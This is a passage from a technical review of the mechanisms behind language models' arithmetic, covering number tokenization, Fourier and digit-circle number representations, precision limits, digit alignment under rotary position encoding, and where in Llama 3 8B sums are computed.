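| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Single-digit tokens have a clear advantage for numbers of three or more digits. The gap between left and right grouping is much smaller. It is already 0.03 for one-digit numbers, where the direction should hardly matter, so these averages are weak evidence for right grouping. Some of the differences may come from the tokenizers, which were taken from three different models and also cut ordinary words differently, or from the number of layers, which Hugging Face adjusted to keep the models the same size.

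In other work, single digits also helped small models, but the results suggest drawbacks. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared two ways of spreading a number over several tokens in small models trained from scratch. Single digits worked best but used the most tokens. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* examined models switched to a controlled grouping of digits through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. None of the alternatives it tested beat standard BPE when general language ability counted as well as arithmetic. Reddy and colleagues tested arithmetic in other numeral systems, such as Devanagari and Thai, where a tokenizer may need several tokens for one digit. Accuracy fell as tokens per digit rose, even after they allowed for the numeral system itself.

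In large pretrained models, the evidence for the output-side explanation is indirect. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared models that use three-digit tokens with Gemma 2 9B, which uses single-digit tokens. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, the three-digit models had separate pathways for the hundreds, tens and units, while Gemma had only one pathway. This would be expected if a model computes only the digits it is about to write, but the models also read their operands differently. Later training makes the evidence even harder to interpret, because it can reward a whole answer instead of each next token.

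Pretrained models also learn the order in which people write numbers, and an order that makes the arithmetic simpler doesn't help much if it was rare in the training data. Writing the units first made addition easy for the small models, but when Dalton asked the finished Olmo model to write its answers this way, its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 85.9% in the usual order on a different set of sums.

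It is therefore risky to compare models on arithmetic without knowing how they split numbers into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without pointing out the difference.

Tokens also affect what a model learns about each number. In an experiment on six-digit addition, *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compared a tokenizer that split numbers into three-digit groups with one that gave most six-digit numbers a single token. With three-digit groups, the vectors for the numbers developed patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a probe could read a number's last digit from them. These patterns did not appear with the six-digit tokens.

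## How precisely numbers are represented inside the model

A model computes with the vectors of its number tokens, so imprecise vectors could cause wrong sums even if every later step worked. Researchers have found that these vectors encode numbers in several ways. Some codes repeat at regular intervals, like the patterns of period 2, 5 and 10 mentioned above. Others represent each decimal digit on its own circle, or order numbers by size on a compressed scale. The amount of noise a model can tolerate depends on which of these codes it uses.

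### Waves and helices

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) traced what the repeating patterns do during a sum. They took GPT-2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.74% of new sums right. They converted the output of each attention and MLP layer into scores for the possible answers. When the model added 15 and 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all even numbers, or of all numbers ending in 8.

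Each of these patterns is roughly a wave over the possible answers. A wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118, so it gives the last digit but not the size of the answer. A wave of period 520 peaks only once in the whole range. The model has difficulty placing that peak exactly on 108, but an approximate position is enough to choose between 98, 108 and 118.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering waves out of the layers' outputs. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the long waves and to 27.1% without the short ones (periods of about 10 or less). As expected, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right units digit when the MLPs lacked long waves, and were off by less than 6 when attention lacked short waves.

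The short waves come from pretraining. A GPT-2-XL trained from random weights on only short sums developed none of them. It got 94.4% of sums right, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small got only 54% right when trained the same way. When the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings (the tokens' vectors before the first layer) from the pretrained model, it got 100% right.

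Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the code in GPT-J as a helix. They approximate the vector of a number a by combining nine quantities, namely a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair places the number on a circle that repeats every T numbers, and the term a stretches the circles along a line, forming a helix. To test whether GPT-J uses this code, researchers replaced an operand's vector with its helix approximation. This raised the score of the corresponding answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. On some other tasks, such as integer division, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same vectors, so it probably isn't the whole code. The helix also describes the computed sum less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J.

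Representing numbers as positions on a straight line would be simpler but much less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is a perfect fit). They then added numbers by adding their positions on the line and taking the nearest number as the answer. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time.

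When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits required a carry, which is evidence against failed carries as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the errors arise in the last stage, where the model turns its internal sum into scores for possible answers, because numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly there. That would fit a code in which the short waves determine the last digit more reliably than the rest of the code determines the number's size.

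Waves in a model's vectors don't prove that it can tell digits apart. *Convergent Evolution* found them even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe could read the last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance. A wave shows that numbers with different last digits differ on average, but the groups still overlap if numbers with the same last digit are widely scattered. In large pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, however, probes read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

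### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models represent each decimal digit of a number on its own circle, with the ten possible values 36 degrees apart. They trained probes to find these circles in Llama 3 8B and in Mistral 7B, which reads numbers one digit at a time. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2000 for training and the other 200 for testing. On average over all but the earliest layers, the probes identified every digit correctly for 91% of the test numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Probes for most other bases were right for 20% or less, and probes that used a single circle with 2,000 positions for the whole number were right for less than 1%.

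The result for Llama is the more surprising one, because nothing in its three-digit tokens marks the separate digits.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should change the digit by 5. In the sum 375 + 0, for example, moving the tens digit should give 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance, and came close in about half. The circles clearly influence the answer but only partly determine it, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that the model may also represent the number in other ways.

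Levy and Geva also point to the errors Llama makes with many operands. With seven operands, most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums with four to eight operands, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. They argue that noise in a single value would instead produce wrong answers close to the right one.

This is good evidence against a plain number line, but it doesn't favour digit circles over a helix. An answer that is 10 too low also has just one wrong digit, unless the correct tens digit is 0.

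### A compressed scale of size

Other studies have looked for a direction in the vectors that corresponds to a number's size. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took groups of numbers near successive powers of ten and found the direction along which their vectors varied most. They then measured the factor by which the gaps between groups changed from one power of ten to the next. This factor would be 10 on a linear scale and 1 on a logarithmic scale. In six models, it ranged from 0.54 to 1.33.

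All of these ratios are much closer to a logarithmic scale than to a linear one, but the evidence is uneven. The chosen direction captured only 31 to 60% of the variation in the vectors, and in Llama 3.1 8B it barely kept the numbers in order. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead fitted the direction to the true values, the ratios ranged from 1.15 to almost 15.

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) compared the distances between the vectors of 26 numbers from 1 to 1000. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to size, so 10 and 11 are about as easy to tell apart as 100 and 110. In the later half of both main models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, a logarithmic scale always fitted the distances better than a linear one. In the best layers of Llama, the logarithmic scale explained 83 to 88% of the variation in the distances,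 while the linear scale explained 14 to 32%.

Whether the models use this scale is less clear. Cacioli shifted Llama's vectors along the direction of size while the model compared two quantities. At layer 5, the shift changed the model's choice about four times as much as a shift in a random direction. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one.

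The earlier study *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) found that nonlinear probes had no clear advantage over linear ones in reading a number's value, and concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. Cacioli attributes this to a logarithmic curve being nearly straight over short stretches, which lets a linear probe still work on it.

### How the codes fit together

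A vector with thousands of entries can hold several codes for a number at once, and some of these codes overlap. The helix's circle of period 10 is also a circle for the units digit, because cos(2πa/10) and sin(2πa/10) depend only on the last digit of a. But a circle for the tens digit differs from a circle of period 100, because it puts all numbers from 30 to 39 at one position and those from 40 to 49 at the next, while the position on a circle of period 100 shifts slightly with every number.

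The difference matters less once the model has the units digit. If that digit is 7, the candidates below 100 are 7, 17, 27 and so on, with neighboring candidates 36 degrees apart on the circle of period 100. A probe for the tens digit could therefore succeed with either code. The published tests don't show which description is better for numbers above 100, and GPT-J seems to represent three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones.

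The logarithmic scale is compatible with both. Cacioli argues that digit structure is real but secondary, because size explained 55 to 63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits only 8 to 15%. But the number of digits doesn't capture which digits a number contains. The number 15 was the only one above 9 in that test that didn't end in 0, so the test could hardly detect a circle for the units digit. Cacioli had planned a separate search for repeating patterns if the logarithmic scale fitted badly, and it never ran. A code can also supply the exact digit while accounting for little of the distance between vectors.

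### How much precision each code needs

On a logarithmic scale, the gap between neighbouring whole numbers shrinks as they grow:

ln(x + 1) − ln(x) = ln(1 + 1/x) ≈ 1/x.

To tell 100 from 101, a model needs a relative precision of about 1%, and to tell 1000 from 1001 it needs about 0.1%. To tell consecutive ten-digit numbers apart, it needs between one part in a billion and one part in ten billion. If the noise in ln(x) has a constant size ε, the model's estimate of x is off by about εx. Noise of 0.01 gives an error of about 1 at 100, 10 at 1000 and 100 million at ten billion.

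On a circle of period T, consecutive whole numbers are 360/T degrees apart, whatever their size. The gap is 36 degrees for a period of 10, 3.6 for 100 and 0.36 for 1000. One circle of period 1000 could in theory represent every three-digit token, but an error of more than 0.18 degrees would put a number closer to its neighbour's position than to its own.

Combining circles avoids this. Once the model has the units digit from the circle of period 10, only ten candidates remain on the circle of period 100, and once it has the last two digits, only ten remain on the circle of period 1000. The candidates are 36 degrees apart in both cases, so the code tolerates errors of almost 18 degrees. Separate digit circles have the same tolerance. Having the last digit also helps when the model represents size on a rough scale, because it then has to distinguish 500 from 510, which takes a precision of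 2% instead of 0.2%.

Levy and Geva suggest that models develop digit codes because these codes tolerate noise. A 1% error turns 120 into about 121 when the number is represented by its size, but it is too small to change any digit represented as a position on its own circle, so later layers can restore the exact number.

### How precise the learned codes are

Early probes decoded numbers inaccurately, which made the models' representations look imprecise. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues showed in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) that much of this inaccuracy came from the probes. They studied the embeddings of 0 to 999 in three families of open models, Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each number has only one embedding, so they trained each probe on some numbers and tested it on others. A probe built from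 waves decoded almost all the unseen numbers exactly in nearly every model, and did better than linear, logarithmic and binary probes. It scored zero on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, which indicates that the pattern was in the original embeddings and was not produced by the probe.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings show little wave structure and the probe read them poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of short sums wrong. A model can therefore add accurately without waves that this probe can read.

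Kadlčík and colleagues then checked whether wrong sums tended to contain operands that the probe misread. The operands ranged from 1 to 499.

| Model | Wrong sums | Share of wrong sums with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.12% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.34% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.22% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.61% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.01% |

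These shares are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all sums contain a misread operand. For Llama 3 1B, we can estimate this. The probe misread four of its tokens (0, 4, 977 and 999), and only the number 4 could be an operand in this test. It would appear in about 0.4% of the sums, but it appeared in 4.6% of the errors. Still, about 95% of this model's errors involved no misread operand.

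In the same model, Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings to fit the wave pattern of the others and left the rest of the model unchanged. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in sums with one of these numbers as an operand or the answer, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication. This suggests that poorly placed embeddings cause some errors, but most of the errors in these sums remained after the adjustment.

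Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, probed numbers in ordinary sentences at every layer of six models. Probes based on waves were usually more than 90% accurate, with the worst results mostly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer generally worked on the other middle layers too, so the models seem to represent numbers in much the same way through most of their layers.

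The least precise estimates come from probes that read only a number's size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B. The median error was 2.3% of the number's value on simple artificial prompts, but 19.06% on text from scientific papers, or about 95 for a number near 500. When two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the probe's estimates identified the larger one no better than guessing.

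Neither figure is good enough for exact addition, but both measure how well one linear probe reads a number's size, not how precisely the model represents the number. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in scientific papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the vector. They also note that the models they tested were 100% accurate at comparing numbers written in the same notation. The models must therefore have had more exact information about these numbers than the probe could read.

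Štefánik and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by strengthening the wave pattern. They constructed a vector that their probe read as the right answer and mixed it into the model's vector when the model was about to answer wrongly. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors. But the inserted vector contained the right answer, so the improvement doesn't show that imprecise waves had caused the errors. In another test, they skipped layers that seemed to disrupt the pattern, and accuracy improved in four of six cases. Both tests covered only multiplication and division.

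### Rounding in the hardware

Computers also store each entry of a vector with limited precision. This limit is separate from noise in the learned code, because storing the entries more exactly would not correct a badly placed embedding. Common formats include float32, which uses 32 bits per value, and bfloat16, which uses 16. Bfloat16 keeps only about eight binary digits, so near 1000 it can store only every fourth whole number. Float32 can store every whole number up to about 16.8 million.

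The circular codes avoid this problem, which would be serious if a model kept a number as a single entry. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring digits are about 0.62 apart, while rounding to bfloat16 shifts a coordinate by at most about 0.002. Cacioli ran the same models in bfloat16 and in another 16-bit format with finer rounding, and the vectors were almost identical, with a correlation of at least 0.9999.

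The number format can matter more when a calculation has many steps. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per internal value can add two n-digit numbers if the width of its vectors grows in proportion to n². To add many long numbers or multiply two of them, it would need a width that grows faster than any polynomial, because single values can't hold the intermediate totals. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input length, a model of constant size can add any quantity of numbers of any length. They treat float32 as a practical example of this logarithmic growth in precision.

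Their experiments with small transformers trained only on arithmetic agree with the theory. In both float32 and bfloat16, these models added two numbers of up to 32 digits with more than 94% accuracy. When they added three numbers, accuracy fell sharply in bfloat16 as the numbers grew longer, but stayed close to perfect in float32.

Feng and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in bfloat16 with a version compressed to 4 bits. Compression made it less accurate on every task, by nearly 20% on longer sums of three numbers. But they compressed the model's stored weights, while the theorems concern the precision of the values it computes as it runs, so the experiment doesn't test the theory directly. The theorems also describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't predict that a model will fail on five three-digit operands. For two operands, they give no reason to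 expect failure even at low precision.

### What this explains about long numbers

If a model represented a 50-digit number only by its size, it would need a precision of about one part in 10^50 to add it exactly, and no measured representation comes near that. Its answers would also have correct leading digits followed by increasingly random ones. But Bie and colleagues found that accuracy was generally better on the lowest digits, which requires some record of the digits separate from the number's size.

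In the models discussed here, each token in the text covers at most three digits, however long the number is, and its embedding usually identifies those digits exactly. A longer number therefore has more tokens, but no token has to be represented more precisely. The regrouping experiment by Zheng and colleagues also supports this, since it almost doubled Llama's accuracy without changing the size of the numbers.

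Precision falls when a model has to fit a long number into one vector. Štefánik and colleagues used the vector of a number's last token in Llama 3.2 1B to recover the token just before it with 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. This would cause errors if the model relied on the last token's vector to represent the whole number, but it doesn't have to, because attention can read the earlier tokens' vectors directly.

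Poor internal representations of numbers therefore explain some errors on short sums, especially in small models, but probably not most errors on long ones. Precision may still matter when the model combines the digits. To decide whether two three-digit tokens produce a carry, the model has to distinguish a sum of 999 from one of 1000, a difference of 0.1%. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account of ten-digit addition in which noise pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between carrying and not carrying.

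## Lining up the right digits in long numbers

On paper, people write one number under the other, with digits of the same place value in the same column. A language model receives both numbers in a single line of text. Before it can write a digit of the answer, its attention heads have to find the digits with that place value in each number, using only the digits' positions in the line.

### Distances that change with every sum

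When each digit is one token and there are no spaces, the digits a model needs to add are always the same distances back from the latest token. If the second operand has n digits and the answer has L, the digit needed from the second operand is L tokens back, and the digit needed from the first is L + n + 1 tokens back. In 147 + 255 = 402, these distances are 3 and 7. Counting back from the equals sign, the model finds the 2 of 255 at distance 3 and the 1 of 147 at distance 7. After it writes the 4, the two tens digits are at those same distances.

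The distances stay the same throughout an answer but differ between sums. They are 20 and 41 when both numbers and the answer have 20 digits, and 50 and 101 when all three have 50. A final carry that makes the answer one digit longer adds 1 to both distances, so the model has to predict this carry even to find the right digits. If the second operand is shorter than the first, its distance at first points to digits of the first operand, which the model has to ignore.

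The model can't label each digit with its place value as it reads, because attention at each position doesn't cover the digits that follow. When the model processes the 1 in 147, the digit's vector can encode that it comes first in the number, but not whether it stands for a hundred or a million. The plus sign is the first position where the model can determine the 1's place value.

Using mismatched distances would produce a misalignment error. For example, if one head finds the digits of 147 using the distance for a three-digit answer, while another finds those of 255 using the distance for a four-digit answer, the model would compute 1470 + 255 = 1725. This is the one-place shift that Bie and colleagues found most often in models with single-digit tokens, though no one seems to have tested whether mismatched distances cause it.

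### How rotary encoding represents distance

Many open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, use rotary position encoding (RoPE). An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can read, and gives the most weight to the best matches. RoPE splits these vectors into pairs of entries, treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, a pair that rotates by g radians per token adds an amount proportional to

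cos(g(i − j) − φ)

to the score, where φ depends on the two vectors before rotation. Position affects the score only through the distance i − j, which is a distance in the text and not a difference in place value.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. The fastest turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest, in the original design, by about 1/10,000 of a radian (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024, *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*). If the fastest pair matches best at a distance of 50, its contribution falls by 46% at 49 or 51, but by only 4% at 44 or 56, because it turns almost a full circle in six tokens. A pair ten times slower separates 50 from 44 better but hardly separates 50 from 49. A head therefore has to combine pairs with different speeds to pick out one digit in a long number.

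Barbero and colleagues proved that RoPE can make attention strongest at any chosen distance. In Gemma 7B they found heads that attend by position alone, such as one that attends to the current token and one that attends to the previous token. These heads attend at fixed distances, but the distance between matching digits in an addition problem depends on the length of the numbers.

Copying a string poses the same problem, because the distance back to each original character depends on the string's length. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer whose position encoding depends only on distance can copy every string of up to five binary digits. Two layers with RoPE can copy much longer strings, because the first layer can compute position information for the second to use. The architecture therefore allows a model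 to retrieve the right characters, but training may not produce this ability.

### What goes wrong as numbers get longer

Long numbers are rare in training data. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues note in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) that integers of 15 or more digits almost never appear in print. A pretrained model has still seen many pairs of tokens that are 50 or 101 tokens apart in ordinary text, but it has had little practice adding digits that far apart.

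A very small model can fail just because a sum is laid out in an unfamiliar way. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and it reached 92% accuracy. When the sums were written with extra leading zeros, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%, although the numbers and carries were the same. Including the longer layout in training raised this to 44%, but the model still failed on real three-digit sums.

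In longer numbers, attention is also spread over more digits. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores. If the right digit's score is 5 higher than that of every other digit, it receives 94% of the attention when the operands have ten digits between them, but only 60% when they have 100. A model can compensate by learning larger gaps between scores, but it is unclear how far pretrained models do this for long sums.

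Even recent large models have trouble keeping their place in long strings of similar tokens. Wen, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two different symbols, ranging from 128 to about 4,000 symbols long. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. In 1,000-symbol strings built from a short repeating block, accuracy was lower when more of the repeats were intact. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that leading models copied random letters almost perfectly but often wrote too many or too few letters when the text contained long runs of one letter.

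Models can copy random text by matching its content. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copy whatever came next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) found that language models can no longer copy text verbatim when these heads are disabled. But in repetitive text, the same few tokens occur in many places, so the model has to rely on position.

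Addition has this difficulty even when the digits are random, because the digits of the answer usually match neither operand. The model can't find its place by searching the operands for the digits it has just written. The copying failures are therefore relevant to arithmetic, although most of the copied strings were much longer than the operands in addition tests.

A model may also start with the right columns and lose its place later, skipping a column or using one twice. In *Number Cookbook*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured wrong digits and wrong answer lengths separately. In integer addition, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 produced answers of about the right length, but the share of correct digits fell sharply as the numbers got longer, so skipped or repeated columns are probably not the main cause of their errors. When models had to pick the larger of two long decimals, which only requires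 copying one of them, their answers for the longest numbers were about 30 to 60 digits too long or too short. Bie and colleagues' misalignment test checks only the first six digits of an answer, so it can't detect a model losing its place after that.

There is little evidence on how much operands of unequal length add to the problem. Bie and colleagues used only operands of equal length. Yang and colleagues varied the length of the shorter number but grouped their results by the longer one.

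### What researchers have seen inside models

There is little internal evidence from pretrained models, because most studies of attention in arithmetic have used short operands. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) identified three heads in Llama 3 8B that contribute to all four basic operations. Each head attends from the last position to a single earlier token, and together they cover both operands and the operator. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) also found separate heads for operands and operators. Such heads can find an operand without lining up digits if the operand is a single token.

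Levy and Geva probed digits only in numbers up to 2000, so their results don't show how a model finds matching columns in two 40-digit numbers. No one seems to have published work that probes a pretrained model for place value as numbers get longer, maps its attention over operands with dozens of digits, or patches the positions of those digits.

Small models trained on a single task have been easier to study. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), the model's attention moved along the two numbers in regular steps as it wrote the answer. The pattern was the same for numbers of 5, 10 and 15 digits, but the researchers had trained on each of these lengths.

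Wen, Zhang and colleagues examined a two-layer RoPE model trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols. When the model failed to copy one 100-symbol string, its last layer attended to the right symbol but also to wrong ones nearby, at regular intervals. In the first layer, some heads matched recent symbols and others attended to the markers around the string, which could serve as reference points for position. The researchers concluded that the model matched symbols by both content and position, and they suspect that large models do the same.

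The clearest link between attention and wrong sums comes from Duan, Shi and Xu (2023), in *From Interpolation to Extrapolation*. They trained a small model on sums of mostly six-digit numbers. Its attention followed the right digits up to the trained length but not beyond it, where accuracy also collapsed. They then trained models whose attention was limited to a window that moved along the operands, and whose position labels repeated in a short cycle. These models added numbers of up to 60 digits with 100% accuracy. Once attention reached the right digits, the rest of the calculation worked at the new lengths. However, the models wrote the units digit first, so they never had to work out carries in advance.

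### Training models with better position labels

Other researchers have changed how small models represent position and tested them on adding numbers longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on numbers of up to five digits. Unlike language models, these models predicted all digits of the answer at once. Models with a separate label for each absolute position got at most 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the 10-digit sums. The best models that used relative distances got 99.9% right at 10 digits and 98.3% at 15, but only 21.3% at 20. One model in a separate analysis reached 57% at 20 digits.

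To find out whether carries caused the failures, they trained models on addition without carries, where 99 and 35 make 24. Models with absolute positions still failed on longer numbers, so carries can't have caused their failures. In contrast, almost all of the 57% model's errors on 20-digit sums occurred when there were at least three carries, two of them in a row, and usually only a few digits were wrong. Relative distances had apparently solved most of the alignment problem but left a problem with carries.

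Two later methods give digits of the same place value the same position label. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which number the digits from the start of each number. They wrote all numbers units first, so a digit's label reflected its place value. Cho, Cha and colleagues (*Position Coupling*, 2024) assigned matching labels to the operands and the answer, padded the numbers with zeros and wrote the answer units first. Both methods started the labels at a random number during training, so the models also learned labels they would need only for longer sums.

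| Small models trained only on arithmetic | Longest operands in training | Length reached | Accuracy at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues, relative distances | 5 digits | 15 digits | up to 98.3% |
| McLeish and colleagues, Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits | up to 99% |
| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 10 digits | 70 digits | over 95% |
| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 20 digits | 135 digits | over 95% |
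| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% |

The 200-digit result was the longest that the setup could test. McLeish and colleagues also report that their models could add numbers of up to 120 digits. They argue that representing each digit's position is a bigger obstacle than the addition itself. The results support this claim for small models but don't show that it holds for a language model, which writes the leading digit first and so has to anticipate carries.

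Place-value labels don't always help. Shintani tried a simplified version of position coupling in the one-layer model, and the model got every sum wrong in the longer layout. It needed some training on that layout.

The same approach has since worked on harder sums. In *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024), a model of about 63 million parameters used one set of labels for place value and another for the order of the operands, and wrote out running totals. After training on up to 10 operands of up to 10 digits each, it was at least 90% accurate with up to 30 operands of up to 30 digits each. Models that wrote the same running totals without these labels failed completely at 13 operands of 13 digits each.

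Wen, Zhang and colleagues trained models closer to ordinary language models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on general text. Their version of RoPE gives each token a row and a column, starting a new row at each line break. After fine-tuning, these models copied long strings far better than the leading models and performed about as well as standard RoPE models on common-sense questions. The study didn't test addition. The columns also count from the left, so the digits of two numbers on separate lines would line up by place value only if the numbers had the same length.

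Adding such methods to a pretrained model has worked poorly. Yang and colleagues tried new position encodings, number formats and tokenizers during fine-tuning, and none matched the unmodified model. Ni reports that studies often find the same problem with Abacus embeddings. These results don't rule out digit alignment as the original problem, because a new position encoding also disrupts what the model learned with the old one.

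### Missing, imprecise or unused information

When a model misaligns digits at an unfamiliar length, its vectors may lack information about which digits belong in the same column, or the information may be too imprecise to tell neighbouring columns apart. It is also possible that the information is exact but the attention heads don't use it. Better position labels could help in all three cases, so their success in small models doesn't show which one applies to pretrained models.

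Some transformer designs can lose position information entirely. Guo and colleagues proved that when certain transformers round their calculations, adding another identical token to a long enough run doesn't change the output, so no later layer can recover the run's length. The proof covers models without position encoding and some that only add a distance penalty to attention scores, but not models that use RoPE.

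They also built a two-layer model whose position code was ambiguous beyond a known length. It tracked position with cycles of 5, 7, 11 and 13 tokens, which together repeat every 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 tokens. The model copied random strings almost perfectly up to 5,000 letters, but its accuracy was 0.35% at 5,008. Pretrained models lose accuracy more gradually as length increases, so their errors identify the position code less clearly.

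When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen2, a pretrained model, how many digits a number had, its accuracy fell from almost 100% in the shortest of four length groups to about 50% in the next and below 5% in the two longest. The model may lack information about the length of longer numbers, or it may use that information internally without being able to report it when asked.

The errors in long sums make missing position information a less likely cause, at least in some large models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, so the model must have lined up the operands correctly as far as the wrong digit. The most common misalignments were of exactly one token, which would also be surprising if models had no position information. These errors fit better with imprecise position information or a wrongly chosen distance, but no direct evidence from inside the models supports either explanation.

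Probes could help separate the three explanations. Researchers could train a probe to read the distance to the matching digits, then test it on longer sums, including ones the model misaligned. If the probe found the exact distance in those sums, the model would have the information but fail to use it. If the probe's estimates were increasingly off by a column or two, the model's information would seem to be imprecise. If even probes trained on long sums found nothing, the information would probably be missing.

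Researchers could also test a pretrained model by forcing its attention onto the right digits, much as Duan and colleagues did in small models. If this corrected the answers, it would show that the errors come from misaligned digits and that the later steps work.

Researchers can separate alignment from carrying, even in closed models, by using sums without carries. If they change one digit of an operand from 2 to 3 and no column reaches 10, only the digit in the same column of the answer should change. If a digit in another column changes instead, the model has matched that operand to the wrong part of the answer.

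## Where in the network each digit is computed

After attention finds the right digits, the model has to add them. Researchers have traced this addition through the layers of a few open models, most often Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 answers a short sum in one pass, so all the information that determines the answer has to reach the last position in the text.

### From the operands to the last position

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested how much of the network is needed for a short sum. They gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers from 0 to 100 and blocked the exchange of information between positions in its early layers by replacing each token's vector with its average over other problems that had the same token in the same place. The vector for 42 still identified 42 but no longer contained information about the other operands. The model could still do the sums when the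 block covered its first 15 layers, but failed when it covered 16.

In a further test, only the last position could read from the others, and only in the next two layers. This reduced network still solved 99.5% of the three-operand sums that the full model got right, so Llama can add three numbers without computing a subtotal at the second number and passing it along. With two operands the figure was only 85.4%, so the full model must also use other routes.

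Yan's patching experiment, described earlier, showed that control of the answer moves to the last position at layer 17. When Yan switched off attention from layer 17 onward, accuracy fell to almost zero, but when attention was off only from layer 18 onward, the model kept at least 99.9% of its correct answers. The MLPs at the last position can therefore finish a three-digit sum in the last 15 layers without further information from the operands. These results closely match those of Mamidanna and colleagues, once we account for the fact that they count layers from 0 and Yan counts from 1.

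Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes to test what is readable at that position in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. The carries became easier to read from about layer 14, and the probes read them almost perfectly by layer 19. The sum also became readable by layer 19, but the probes read its separate digits with high accuracy only after about layer 28. Yan also applied the model's final scoring step to earlier layers, a method called the logit lens, and found that the correct answer first ranked top somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

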